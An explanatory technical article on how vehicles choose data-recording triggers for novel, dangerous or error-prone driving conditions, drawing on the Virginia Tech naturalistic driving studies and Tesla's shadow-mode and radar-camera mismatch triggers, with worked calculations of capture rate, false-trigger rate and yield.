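# Choosing on-board triggers for recording unusual operating conditions

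## What an on-board trigger does and how its errors are counted

An on-board trigger is a rule or score that software in a moving vehicle computes to decide whether to save a stretch of sensor data. Some cars and aircraft carry learned models, which are programs trained on examples to find objects in an image, predict what other road users will do, or steer. To retrain and test these models, developers want recordings of situations that the models handle badly or have not encountered.

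Vehicles can't keep all the data their sensors produce. *The Smart Black Box* (Yao and Atkins, 2019) puts the raw output of a car with several cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) at up to 1 gigabyte per second, or up to 3.6 terabytes an hour. People couldn't watch all the footage either. *Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) reports that a single fleet vehicle can produce dozens of hours of camera footage a week, and nearly all of it shows routine driving.

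### From sensor to reviewer

A trigger makes one decision per window, which might be ten seconds of an ordinary drive. Incoming data go into a ring buffer, a memory that keeps the most recent data by overwriting the oldest. In Yao and Atkins's design, the buffer holds seconds or minutes of raw data. The design also has an on-board store for days or weeks of selected recordings and a cloud database for the whole fleet.

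The triggers run while the buffer keeps replacing old data with new. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which one component maintains a cache of current signals and each trigger tests its own conditions against it, for example whether a detector counts more than five people in view. A trigger runs its test only when relevant new data have arrived and its set checking rate allows it. The results are combined with an OR gate, so if any trigger fires, the system stores the cache with the names of the triggers that fired. A reviewer can later use these names to trace each pointless recording to the trigger that caused it.

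A trigger usually fires after the cause of the event has appeared. By the time a car brakes hard, the child or cardboard box in its path has been in view for a while. The software therefore saves the buffer, which still holds the preceding seconds, and keeps recording for some seconds afterward. Crash recorders have long worked this way. *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021) describes event data recorders that fire on an impact or an engine fault and log low-volume vehicle data leading up to and during the event. In the United States, regulation sets the length of the pre-crash record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's rule *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised it from 5 seconds at two samples per second to 20 seconds at ten, or from about 10 samples of each signal to 200. Carmakers were to comply from September 1, 2027, but after they petitioned, NHTSA (2026) delayed the requirement,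 which will now phase in over four years from September 1, 2028.

The saved clip then waits on board for upload and can still be lost. When its memory is full, a recorder loses the newest clips if it stops recording and the oldest if it overwrites. Yao and Atkins instead give each recording a value and delete the least valuable. A person then watches each surviving clip and marks whether it shows the kind of condition the developers wanted to record.

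### Novel conditions, dangerous events and model errors

What the developers are after needs pinning down, because three different targets go by the name of "interesting data".

A novel condition is a situation absent, or nearly absent, from the data developers used to train and test the fielded model. A plausible example is a flock of birds in a self-driving car's path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows one in a collection of rare scenes from Waymo's driving logs.

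Yao and Atkins define dangerous events by vehicles' positions and speeds. They count crashes, decelerations beyond about 4.4 metres per second squared, and "conflicts", in which another car cuts in and the recording car is then inside a zone from 30 feet behind the other car's rear bumper to 4 feet ahead of its front bumper. These definitions do not depend on what a learned model has seen before.

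A model error is a wrong output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a detector to find the runway in images of a landing approach. On about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images, the detector missed the runway, reported one where there was none, or drew its box too far off.

Novelty, danger and model error can each occur without the other two. If a flock of birds takes off from the road long before the car arrives, and the model has correctly reported an obstacle throughout, the window is novel but harmless and contains no error. If a lead car brakes sharply in the sort of queue that is common in the training data, and the model tracks it without error, the window is only dangerous. If the model misses a parked van on the far side of a familiar street, the window contains an error but is neither novel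 nor dangerous.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) also shows that novelty and error do not always coincide, at least for image classifiers. Moderately brightening the test photographs of a standard ten-class dataset reduced a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so it still classified most of the altered images correctly. A classifier also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, so errors can occur on familiar inputs too.

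They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which they could do because they knew where each image came from, and measured what share of the classifier's errors it would catch. In tests where the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object outside the classifier's list, the median was below 93%, so in most of those tests the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. I expect it would miss a larger share on the road. Those tests mixed whole datasets of unfamiliar images with the familiar ones, whereas in traffic unfamiliar scenes are rare and most of a model's errors probably occur in ordinary ones.

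Leaving the operational design domain (ODD) is a separate matter. The ODD is the set of declared conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a system is approved to operate. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 images in their training set lay inside the approach cone they had declared as the ODD, and they dropped the rest before training. Had they kept them, the detector would have been trained on many conditions in which it was not approved to operate.

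### The families of trigger

No on-board signal measures any of these targets directly. Each family of trigger uses a stand-in:

- Motion thresholds save a window when a measured quantity, such as deceleration, passes a fixed limit.
- Comparison with the driver uses shadow mode, in which a model runs in the vehicle without acting, and saves the window when the model's choice differs from the driver's.
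- Cross-checks between sensors or models save a window when two sources that ought to agree do not, as when the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar finds empty road.
- Predictive uncertainty is a model's own estimate of how unsure its output is, and a high value saves the window.
- Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores are numbers that say how far an input lies from the data a model trained on.
- Rarity scores compare the new window with what the recorder or the fleet has already stored, and favour windows with few near relatives there.
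- ODD checks compare current conditions with the declared ones and save a window when the vehicle leaves them.

Most of these triggers use a fixed definition of normal. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Big Data to Fast Data* that a rule set once by developers, or a score from a model trained once, will treat the hundredth recording of the same situation like the first. Even an OOD score has this weakness, since its reference data do not change until the next retraining.

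### False triggers, captures and yield

Three numbers describe how well a trigger does against a chosen target. The capture rate is the share of the sought windows that the trigger saves, and the rest are misses. The false-trigger rate is the share of ordinary windows that set it off. The yield is the share of saved windows that turn out, on review, to be of the kind sought. Write *c* for the capture rate, *f* for the false-trigger rate and *p* for the frequency of the sought condition among all windows. Then

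yield = (*c* × *p*) / (*c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The numerator is the share of all windows that the trigger correctly saves, and the denominator is that share plus the share it saves by mistake.

As a hypothetical example of the formula, suppose 1,000 cars each drive one hour a day. An hour holds 360 ten-second windows, so the fleet produces 360,000 windows a day. If 36 of them, one in 10,000, show a novel condition, a trigger with a 90% capture rate saves about 32 of the 36. If its false-trigger rate is 1%, it also saves about 3,600 ordinary windows, so its yield is only 0.9%.

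| False-trigger rate | Novel windows saved per day | Ordinary windows saved per day | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 3,600 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 32 | 360 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 32 | 4 | 90% |

Improving the capture rate barely raises the yield. A trigger that caught all 36 novel windows at a 1% false-trigger rate would still have a yield of only 1.0%, because ordinary windows outnumber novel ones by 9,999 to 1, so even 1% of them far outnumber the novel ones. The yield reaches one half when the false-trigger rate falls to roughly the capture rate times the frequency, which for this fleet is 0.009%. If the sought condition occurred in one window in a hundred, the original trigger, with its 1% false-trigger rate, would have a yield of about 48%.

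If each saved clip runs for 30 seconds, reviewers have about 30 hours of video to watch each day with the 1% trigger and 34 minutes with the 0.01% trigger.

The formula treats the false-trigger rate as constant, but false triggers come in clumps. If a smeared camera sets off one car's trigger in every window for an hour, it adds 360 false triggers, ten times the whole fleet's daily total at a 0.01% rate. A team that tunes for a low average rate also needs some limit on how often a single car can save.

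Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's logs for rare scenes, using automatic rules and a multimodal language model. The search flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Reviewers kept 30% of the flagged miles, which is the yield, so the wrongly flagged miles came to about 0.075% of all miles. The search used stored logs with automatic labels for objects, their tracks and the map. An on-board trigger has a harder task because it must decide using the vehicle's own computer, before the buffer is overwritten.

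The measures also depend on which target one counts against. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors on their runway detector, one for the ODD, one for unfamiliar images and one for signs of trouble inside the model. They built the monitors to reject bad outputs, but a recording trigger could use the same signals. Together the monitors caught 48% of the images on which the detector erred (the capture rate) and wrongly rejected 31% of all images, which gives a false-trigger rate of 39% and a yield of 24%. Picking images at random would have done almost as well, since 20% of them held an error. Counting against model errors is a bit unfair to the ODD monitor, because its job is to reject any image from outside the declared conditions, and each such image that the detector handles correctly counts as a false trigger.

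### Why misses are harder to count

Each false trigger saves a clip, so reviewers can count the clips that show nothing unusual, as they did for real cars in the Virginia Tech driving studies. Almost every window is ordinary, so the total number of windows can serve as the denominator for the false-trigger rate. Missed events can't be counted this way because the ring buffer overwrites their data within seconds or minutes.

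A good trigger and a poor one can therefore produce the same yield. Suppose the reviewers of the invented fleet find 32 novel windows a day among some 3,600 saved ones. The trigger could be capturing 90% of about 36 novel windows a day or 10% of about 320, and the reviewers cannot tell which from the saved data alone.

Waymo's figures have the same gap, even though the company still had the logs. Xu and colleagues say that their rare scenes make up less than 0.03% of driving, but the human review they describe covered only the flagged miles. Any rare scenes in the other 6.38 million miles would raise the true frequency, and the 30% yield doesn't show how many there were.

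Developers can't estimate the missed windows from the saved ones either, because triggers do not miss at random. A hard-braking trigger, for example, will never save a window in which the driver slows gently for a flock of birds, however many such flocks the fleet meets. Developers have to look at data that no trigger chose, for instance through random baseline recording, which saves a small random share of windows regardless of the triggers. Finding misses this way takes a lot of review. At a 90% capture rate, the invented fleet misses between three and four novel windows a day among more than 356,000 unsaved ones, so a reviewer would have to watch about 275 hours of randomly chosen driving to expect to find one. Methods that combine several triggers can estimate misses with less work.

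## Hard braking and other motion thresholds: the Virginia Tech driving studies

The simplest on-board trigger saves a window of data when a motion signal passes a fixed limit. Cars already have the accelerometers and speed sensors it needs, and comparing a reading with a limit takes almost no computing power. Some of the most detailed public evidence on how well such triggers work comes from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which fitted volunteers' cars with cameras, radar and motion sensors and recorded their everyday driving.

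*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) reports almost 43,000 hours of driving recorded in 100 cars around Washington, DC. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) describes a successor study under the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2). That study covered about 3,400 drivers at six American sites between 2010 and 2013 and produced 5,512,900 usable trip files. The cars in both studies recorded continuously. Software then searched the recordings for motion beyond certain limits, and trained reviewers watched the video of each flagged event and marked it valid if it showed a crash, a near-crash or a milder conflict.

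### What a motion rule specifies

A motion rule has up to four settings. The level is the limit the signal must pass, usually stated in g, the acceleration of a falling object (9.8 metres per second squared). The duration is how long the signal must stay past the level, which keeps a single noisy sample from setting off the trigger. A minimum speed excludes parking and crawling in queues. A merging time joins triggers that are close together, so a driver who brakes, eases off and brakes again within two seconds produces one clip.

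The SHRP 2 team started from the settings below. Most of the rules merged triggers that occurred within two seconds of each other. Yaw rate is how fast a car turns about its vertical axis, and jerk is how fast its acceleration changes.

| Rule | Condition | Time | Minimum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Deceleration of 0.65 g or more | One sample | None |
| Freeway braking | Deceleration of 0.3 g or more on a freeway | One sample | None |
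| Forward acceleration | 0.50 g or more | One sample | None |
| Lateral acceleration | 0.75 g or more to either side | At least 0.2 s | None |
| Yaw rate | Turning at 8 degrees per second one way, then 8 the other way | Within 0.75 s | 13.4 m/s |
| Swerve | Yaw rate changes by more than 15 degrees per second, per second, first one way and then the other | Within 2 s | 5 m/s |
| Evasive steering | Lateral acceleration changes faster than 1.0 g per second | At least 0.8 s | 5 m/s |
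| Jerk | Braking grows faster than 1.0 g per second | 1 s | 5 m/s |

In cars whose internal network reported it, the software also flagged any activation of the anti-lock brakes, traction control, stability control or airbags.

A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in just over two seconds when braking at 0.65 g and in almost five at 0.3 g. Drivers in town often brake at 0.3 g, which is presumably why Hankey and colleagues applied that limit only where a road map placed the car on a freeway. To apply such a rule while driving, a vehicle needs a map and its own position. The Smart Black Box's limit of 4.4 metres per second squared, about 0.45 g, falls between 0.3 g and 0.65 g. The jerk rule looks too strict to be of much use, since braking that increases by 1 g per second for a full second ends near the limit of tyre grip on dry asphalt. The team's performance table does not include the jerk rule.

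A lower braking threshold can be usable if the trigger also checks a second signal. The 100-Car team's braking rule fired at 0.6 g under any circumstances, and at 0.5 g if the time-to-collision was four seconds or less. Time-to-collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has four seconds. Between 0.4 and 0.5 g, the rule required both the short time-to-collision and a gap of no more than 100 feet. Braking at 0.45 g therefore sets off the trigger when the driver is close behind a slowing van, but not when the driver is stopping for a red light on an empty road.

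### What the 100-Car rules found

Dingus and colleagues chose their limits when they had about a tenth of the data they expected. They first set every rule very loosely, had reviewers judge everything the rules flagged, and counted the valid and invalid candidates. Then they tightened the limits step by step and recounted, aiming for a miss rate below 10% and a false-alarm rate below 30%.

The researchers had based their early expectations largely on data from long-haul truck drivers, but car drivers braked, accelerated and steered far more variably. The team decided to keep misses low and accept the false alarms. Reviewers viewed more than 110,000 candidates to confirm 10,548, or roughly one in ten. At 90 seconds each, the candidates amounted to about 2,750 hours of video, around 6% of everything the cars recorded.

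This way of tuning counts a miss only when the loosest setting flags an event and a tighter one drops it. Events that never moved the sensors past the loosest setting are missed too, but they aren't counted.

*Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) later broke the results down by rule. About 20 thresholds had produced over 120,000 triggers, of which about 11,500 were valid. The valid triggers came from 9,123 events: 68 crashes, 760 near-crashes and 8,295 critical incidents, the study's name for milder conflicts. Valid triggers outnumber events because one hard stop can set off several rules. The last column of the table is the yield, calculated from the two counts before it.

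| Rule | Invalid triggers | Valid triggers | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear time-to-collision | 866 | 440 | 34% |
| Longitudinal acceleration (mostly braking) | 7,937 | 3,675 | 32% |
| Side cutoff | 853 | 261 | 23% |
| Forward time-to-collision | 25,536 | 5,371 | 17% |
| Lateral acceleration | 3,269 | 88 | 2.6% |
| Yaw rate | 84,648 | 1,651 | 1.9% |
| Side yaw | 1,396 | 15 | 1.1% |
| Lane solid | 1,209 | 8 | 0.7% |
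| Side blind spot | 1,507 | 4 | 0.3% |
| Lane abort | 1,206 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Side blinker | 3,845 | 3 | 0.1% |

The 43,000 hours contain about 15.5 million ten-second windows, so the false-trigger rate was roughly 0.05% for the braking rule, 0.16% for forward time-to-collision and 0.55% for yaw rate. At 0.05%, a third of the braking triggers could be valid only because the study counted a broad range of events, 9,123 in all, or about one in every 1,700 windows. Crashes and near-crashes alone occurred in about one window in 19,000, and the rules together produced at least 145 triggers for each one.

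Better limits alone would not have reliably separated near-crashes from harmless driving. Dingus and colleagues found that a car's motion in a near-crash was "virtually identical" to its motion in common, harmless situations, and concluded that no purely numerical definition of a near-crash was feasible without some human checking. The human reviewers also made errors, and in three tests their judgments agreed with an expert's 88% of the time on average.

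### The rule with 84,648 invalid triggers

The yaw-rate rule was meant to find sudden steering. It fired when a car moving at 15 miles per hour or more turned at over 4 degrees per second in both directions within three seconds. It accounted for 64% of all invalid triggers, so dropping it would have saved more reviewing time than any other change.

Dropping the yaw rule would also have lost events that no other rule caught. Sudweeks found that 17.1% of the 8,509 events (1,452) set off only the yaw rule, and 15.8% (1,348) set off only the braking rule. The counts come from Sudweeks's slides on the same data. The yaw rule produced about 58 invalid triggers for each event that it alone caught, and the braking rule produced about six. The overlap between the rules also gives some information about the events that all of them missed.

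A single car produced about 65,000 yaw triggers, three quarters of the total. If it covered the average distance for the study, about 430 hours of driving, its yaw rule fired about every 24 seconds of driving for a year. Sudweeks thought such high counts probably came from faulty hardware or data, and excluded every vehicle with 800 or more yaw triggers, including this one. The remaining cars produced at most 21,300 yaw triggers in total, and if nearly all the valid triggers were theirs, close to 8% of their triggers were valid.

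The 100-Car reviewers could deal with the faulty car afterwards, but a vehicle that saves only what its triggers select can't, because false clips take up storage and upload capacity needed for real ones. Its software therefore needs to check how often its triggers fire. Sudweeks's cut-off of 800 triggers comes to about two per hour for a car with the average driving time. A fleet could stop a rule on any car that exceeds a similar rate and report the car for repair. It would be better to suspend that one rule than all recording, since a broken yaw sensor is not evidence of a problem with the brakes.

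The SHRP 2 team also built a noise filter into the yaw rule. Its software compared the signal with copies of itself shifted by one, two and three samples and discarded the candidate if any correlation was negative. In a real swerve the yaw rate changes smoothly, so neighbouring samples are similar, whereas a noisy sensor's readings tend to jump up and down from one sample to the next. Hankey and colleagues warn that the number of comparisons suits data recorded at ten samples per second and may need to change at other rates.

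Another approach replaces the fixed limit with one that adapts to each vehicle. Wu, Chen and Liang (2026), in *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Pothole Detection via Onboard Event Screening and Federated Temporal Segmentation*, argue that a fixed acceleration threshold can't account for differences in speed, suspension, sensor mounting, road material and driving style. They study potholes, but the argument also applies to braking and steering. A small program on each vehicle models the normal spread of vertical acceleration on smooth road as a mixture of bell curves. It marks samples that fit the mixture badly, groups them into candidate events and uploads only those segments, with position, speed and time. A server then sorts potholes from manholes and speed bumps, a distinction too fine for the program in the car.

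The idea has a precedent in the 100-Car study, which defined milder conflicts by comparing a manoeuvre with the same driver's usual control inputs. The drawback of this approach is that any behaviour a car repeats often enough is treated as normal. The yaw rule on the faulty car would have stopped producing false triggers, but it would probably also have missed a genuine swerve. If a driver braked late at every junction, the limit for that car would rise until only extreme braking exceeded it.

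### A second stage to reject false triggers

Sudweeks tried adding a classifier to examine each yaw trigger before a person did, rather than changing the limit. The test set held 10,950 triggers from light vehicles in which only the yaw rule had fired, for two to three seconds. Reviewers had marked 10,330 of them invalid. The other 620 were 5 crashes, 51 near-crashes and 564 critical incidents.

Sudweeks turned each trigger into a smooth curve of yaw rate against time and flipped curves as needed so that all began in the same direction. Sudweeks then stretched or squeezed the time axis so that the curves crossed zero, the point where a car switches turning direction, at the same moment. A finer alignment using the whole curve followed. Without these steps, a classifier that compares curves point by point would treat the same swerve made at slightly different speeds as different.

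The classifier was a version of linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighting of the inputs that best separates two groups. This version was suited to inputs as closely correlated as neighbouring points on a curve. Sudweeks trained it on a mixture in which 58% of triggers were valid and tested it on the natural mixture, in which about 6% were valid. A classifier trained on the natural mixture could have scored well by labelling every trigger invalid.

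The classifier rejected 42% of the invalid triggers. Sudweeks reports in the summary that it kept 92% of crashes and 81% of near-crashes, but the results table lists 94% and 83%. The crash percentage is based on only five cases, so each missed crash lowers it by 20 points. The interval across 1,000 resampled runs was 80% to 100%.

With two stages in a row, the capture rates multiply, and so do the false-trigger rates. In the results table, the second stage passes about 83% of valid triggers and 58% of invalid ones, so the ratio of valid to invalid clips rises by a factor of 0.83/0.58, or about 1.4. Reviewers would have watched about 6,500 clips instead of 10,950, and the share of valid clips would have risen from 5.7% to 7.9%. That is a useful saving in labour and much better than discarding 42% at random, but the great majority of clips would still have been invalid. Sudweeks suggests that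 knowing whether there was a vehicle ahead might separate the groups better.

On a vehicle, this second stage would need little computation, since it runs only on windows that the first stage has flagged. Wrong rejections would matter more than they did in the study, because the vehicle's ring buffer overwrites the rejected data, whereas the study kept it on disk. If the software kept a small random share of the rejected clips, reviewers could estimate how many real events the second stage was losing.

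### The SHRP 2 results

The SHRP 2 team ran a dozen rules over the 5,512,900 trip files. By the 2016 report, the database held 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, some of them reported by participants or noticed by analysts watching video for other reasons. The table shows the number and share of each rule's triggers that proved valid. "Milder conflict" means what the team called a crash-relevant conflict, an evasive manoeuvre less urgent than in a near-crash.

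| Rule | Crash | Near-crash | Milder conflict | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, 0.65 g | 626 | 3,950 | 4,680 | 22% |
| Freeway braking, 0.3 g | 28 | 1,500 | 2,746 | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes | 456 | 1,462 | 2,549 | 4% |
| Yaw rate | 25 | 61 | 48 | 3% |
| Lateral acceleration | 218 | 71 | 48 | 2% |
| Forward acceleration | 241 | 41 | 25 | 2% |
| Evasive steering | 384 | 56 | 42 | 1% |
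| Traction control | 96 | 22 | 101 | 1% |
| Stability control | 17 | 6 | 39 | 1% |
| Swerve | 32 | 17 | 28 | under 1% |
| Airbag | 1 | 0 | 0 | under 1% |

The rows count triggers, and one event can appear in several rows. The braking row has more near-crash triggers than there are near-crashes in the database, probably because some events contained several bursts of braking more than two seconds apart.

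Braking had the best yield of these rules, with 22% of its triggers valid, but that figure includes the milder conflicts. The row implies about 42,000 braking triggers, and only 11% of them belonged to a crash or a near-crash. Despite its yield, the braking rule fired in at most 626 of the 1,549 crashes, or 40%. Evasive steering had one of the worst yields, but 384 of its 482 valid triggers were crashes. This is probably because 1,270 of the crashes in the database were minor contacts or low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn, which jolt a car sideways without much braking. A team that kept only the three rules with the best yields would have lost many of the crashes that involved no hard braking.

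Faults in the data probably explain the low yield in the airbag row. One valid trigger at a yield below 1% means more than a hundred triggers, and it is hard to believe that a hundred airbags inflated in otherwise uneventful drives. The software had to find the airbag signal on each car's internal network, and it probably misread the signal on some cars.

The yaw-rate row shows how much a stricter rule can reduce the number of valid triggers. The SHRP 2 rule required twice the yaw rate of the 100-Car rule, in a quarter of the time and at twice the speed. It produced 134 valid triggers, while the 100-Car rule produced 1,651 from a fleet about one thirtieth of the size. The comparison isn't exact, because SHRP 2's reviewers took the most violent candidates first and watched parts of only 6.7% of the trip files, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

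### Crash recorders

Crash recorders use a far stricter threshold than either study. US regulation (49 CFR Part 563) sets their trigger at a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, an average of about 1.5 g. A car braking at 0.65 g loses only 3.4 km/h in that time, and even at 1 g it loses 5.3 km/h, so braking cannot set off the recorder without a collision.

A limit like this causes almost no false triggers and needs very little storage, but the recorder misses every near-crash and probably most of the 1,270 minor contacts and tyre strikes in SHRP 2.

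*Event Data Recorder Duration Study* (Chen, Tatem and Gabler, 2022) examined how many seconds before a crash a recorder should keep. Most recorders kept at most five, which in some crashes was too short to show what the driver had done. The crash records couldn't show how much longer would be enough, so the researchers used the continuous recordings from the 100-Car and SHRP 2 studies.

### What complete recordings made possible

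Dingus and colleagues recorded continuously for the same reason. They wrote that if they had fixed the triggers beforehand, they might have permanently lost valuable events. With the full recordings, they could start with loose limits and tighten them, rerun a rule after correcting it, and exclude the car with the faulty yaw sensor. Hankey and colleagues could recommend that others run new rules on the forward radar data years after the drives had ended.

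A vehicle that discards most of its data can't recover a window it didn't save. Its developers can use the saved clips to work out what a stricter limit would have kept, because every clip that passes 0.65 g also passes 0.5 g, but they can't work out what a looser limit would have added. A fleet should therefore begin with limits that are too loose and tighten them. Before that, a few vehicles should record continuously for a while, as the 100-Car study did with its first tenth of the data.

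SHRP 2 ran one rule on board. When the recording unit detected motion that might indicate a crash, it immediately sent a snippet of data to an analyst. For everything else, the unit stored the whole drive.

### What motion thresholds can't see

Even with complete recordings, the SHRP 2 team expected to have missed some events, including substantially more near-crashes than crashes. They expected the missed crashes to be mostly minor, because reviewers had started with the most violent motion and worked down. They were less confident that the missed near-crashes were minor, because the violence of a car's motion is a poorer guide to how serious a near-crash was. They gave the example of a car nearly hitting the side of the participant's vehicle, which may not trigger any motion rule if the participant doesn't brake or swerve.

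Drivers flagged some of these events by pressing a button. Each SHRP 2 car had this button, which also started a 30-second audio recording, and 15% of presses led to a valid event, the second-highest rate, behind braking. Some of those events had happened to other vehicles in front of the participant. An automated car with nobody on board has no equivalent of this button.

The button matters more to a developer looking for novel conditions than it did to the safety researchers, who were looking for events that motion rules are well suited to catch. Both studies defined a near-crash by a rapid evasive manoeuvre, regardless of what was on the road, and the 100-Car team offered braking above 0.5 g as a guide. Dingus and colleagues found that the driver had been looking away from the road just before almost 80% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes. A driver who looks up from a phone and sees that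 the queue has stopped will brake hard in a familiar scene, and the clip is valid for the study but useless to the developer. Software doesn't brake hard for this reason, so the yields in these tables wouldn't carry over to a car that drives itself.

A driver who slows gently for a flock of birds might reach only 0.1 g, which would not trigger any of the rules in either study. If the limit were lowered to 0.1 g to catch this, a car would save a clip at almost every junction. Even at 0.3 g, and only on freeways, 92% of SHRP 2's triggers were false.

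## When driver and system disagree: Tesla's fleet triggers and a measured test

When a driver slows gently for a flock of birds, the accelerometer barely registers it, so no motion-based trigger records the scene. The car can still record it by comparing the driver's actions with those of a driving model running in shadow mode. If the model would have held its speed while the driver slowed by 10 km/h, the difference is large enough to detect, however gentle the braking was.

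Tesla made this approach famous. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits it as the first company to propose selecting data in shadow mode on mass-produced cars. In practice, Tesla compared its model's output with much more than the driver's actions.

### Tesla's hand-written triggers

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the company's triggers in a talk in June 2021. Tesla wanted a network that could estimate the distance, speed and acceleration of other vehicles from camera video alone, and needed clips of situations where the network went wrong. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* reports 221 triggers, all written by hand. The team took four months to develop them, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021).

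Accounts of the talk describe only a few of the 221:

- Two cameras give inconsistent detections.
- The radar detects a target and the camera does not.
- The box that the network draws around an object shakes by more than a set amount.
- The car enters or leaves a tunnel.
- A nearby car has something on its roof.

The tunnel and roof-load triggers save scenes that engineers expected to be hard, whether or not driver and system disagree or the network makes a mistake. When asked at the talk whether Tesla could automate trigger writing, Karpathy thought it would be very tricky. He said that general-purpose triggers would not match the ways the network really fails, and that a person has to guess that tunnels will be a problem. Once somebody has had the idea, language models can now write the code for such a trigger, as in the prototype by Reis and colleagues.

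Tesla installed each version of the new network on customers' cars in shadow mode. Software compared the new network's output with that of the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. The team looked at the errors, adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions, added similar examples to the training set, and retrained the network. It repeated this cycle seven times.

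The resulting dataset held one million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours of driving. It took up 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 gigabytes per clip.

### The radar and camera mismatch trigger, step by step

Su, in a report for the Chinese outlet 42HOW, explains the condition behind Tesla's radar trigger, but the code is not public. A rule of this kind has to go through roughly these steps, and the limits in them are only illustrations:

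1. The radar sends out radio waves. It works out an object's distance from the delay of the echo and its closing speed from the echo's change in frequency. Meanwhile, the network estimates the distance and speed of every object in the camera images.
2. For each radar object, the software looks for a camera object nearby, say within 3 metres and 2 metres per second.
3. If a radar object in the car's lane has no camera partner for half a second, the trigger fires. The half second stops a single stray echo from setting it off.
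4. The car saves the buffer and uploads the clip.
5. Networks too large to run in a car label the clip. They can play the video backward as well as forward, so a vehicle that is plain to see at the eighth second helps them find it at the second. People then check and correct the labels.
6. If the car's network missed a real vehicle, the clip goes into the training set. If there was no vehicle, the trigger was false.

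The mismatch doesn't show which sensor was wrong. Yoney (2021), in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru*, mentions false radar readings from manhole covers and overpasses. *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on the talk, describes the radar losing the car ahead during very hard braking and then picking it up again. A rule that also covered camera objects with no matching radar detection would fire then, although the camera was right. Researchers can count how often each sensor is wrong by running such rules on labelled recordings.

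Karpathy's remark that vision was getting to the point of being about 100 times better than radar suggests how low the yield had become. He was speaking loosely, not reporting a measured error rate. But if the radar made 100 mistakes for each one by the camera network, and the two never erred at the same time, then 100 of every 101 mismatches would be the radar's fault, and the yield of camera errors would be about 1%.

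### What Tesla has not published

The talk gave the number of triggers, some examples, the loop and the size of the dataset. Tesla has not published a false-trigger rate, a capture rate or a yield for any of the 221 triggers. Karpathy reported that the camera-only system had higher precision and recall than the older one, but those figures measure how well the network detects vehicles, not how well the triggers find useful clips.

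The improvement over seven rounds is some evidence that the clips were useful. It doesn't show that the triggers chose them better than a simpler method would have, because the network would probably have improved with more data of almost any kind. To find out, Tesla could train one copy of the network on triggered clips and another on the same number of randomly chosen clips, then test both on recordings that were collected without the triggers and not used in training. If Tesla has done this, it hasn't released the result.

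### After the radar

Tesla had begun shipping cars without radar three weeks before the talk. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop* quotes Karpathy explaining the decision with a question from Elon Musk, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Musk's answer was vision. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Tesla removed radar from its US-built Model 3 and Model Y cars, and the next test version of its driving software stopped using radar.

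The mismatch trigger cannot run on a car without radar. Older cars still had radar, so in principle Tesla could have kept using them to collect data. On newer cars, the team could still compare one camera with another, and the new network with an old one or with the driver's actions.

If the arithmetic above is roughly right, dropping the trigger saved reviewers from watching a great many clips of overpasses. It also meant losing the one clip in a hundred that mattered most, in which the radar found a vehicle that the cameras had missed. Comparing cameras with each other is a poor replacement, since low sun or heavy spray can affect several of them together. Marc Pollefeys, a professor at ETH Zurich, told IEEE Spectrum that the chance of three different sensors making the same mistake at once is vanishingly small. A mismatch trigger depends on that independence because it can only find errors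 that its two sources don't share.

Comparing the system with the driver still catches some camera-related faults. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, lists "phantom braking", a harsh and sudden slowdown that it associates with the move from radar to cameras alone. If the model in shadow mode outputs a hard-braking command on an empty road while a person is driving, the driver carries on and the disagreement is obvious.

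### Tesla's triggers in 2025 and 2026

Tesla has since replaced its separate networks with a single one that takes in video and outputs steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, said in an October 2025 talk that it still used triggers. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), the transcript of that talk, lists three ways of picking data: explicit triggers, small networks that each look for a particular scenario, and constant comparison of what the model predicted with what then happened.

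The last of these needs neither radar nor a driver's judgment. If the model predicts that the car ahead will stay in its lane and the car swerves two seconds later, the software can score the prediction from the cameras alone. It could therefore run in Tesla's driverless taxis, which have no driver to compare with. It won't find an object that the cameras miss both when the prediction is made and when it is checked.

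Teslarati reports that the fleet drives the equivalent of 500 years every day, or about 1.6 billion ten-second windows. At a false-trigger rate of 0.01%, a single trigger running on every car would save about 158,000 ordinary clips a day. False triggers alone would fill a dataset of one million clips in less than a week. Tesla must be using much stricter trigger limits or running its triggers on a small part of the fleet at a time.

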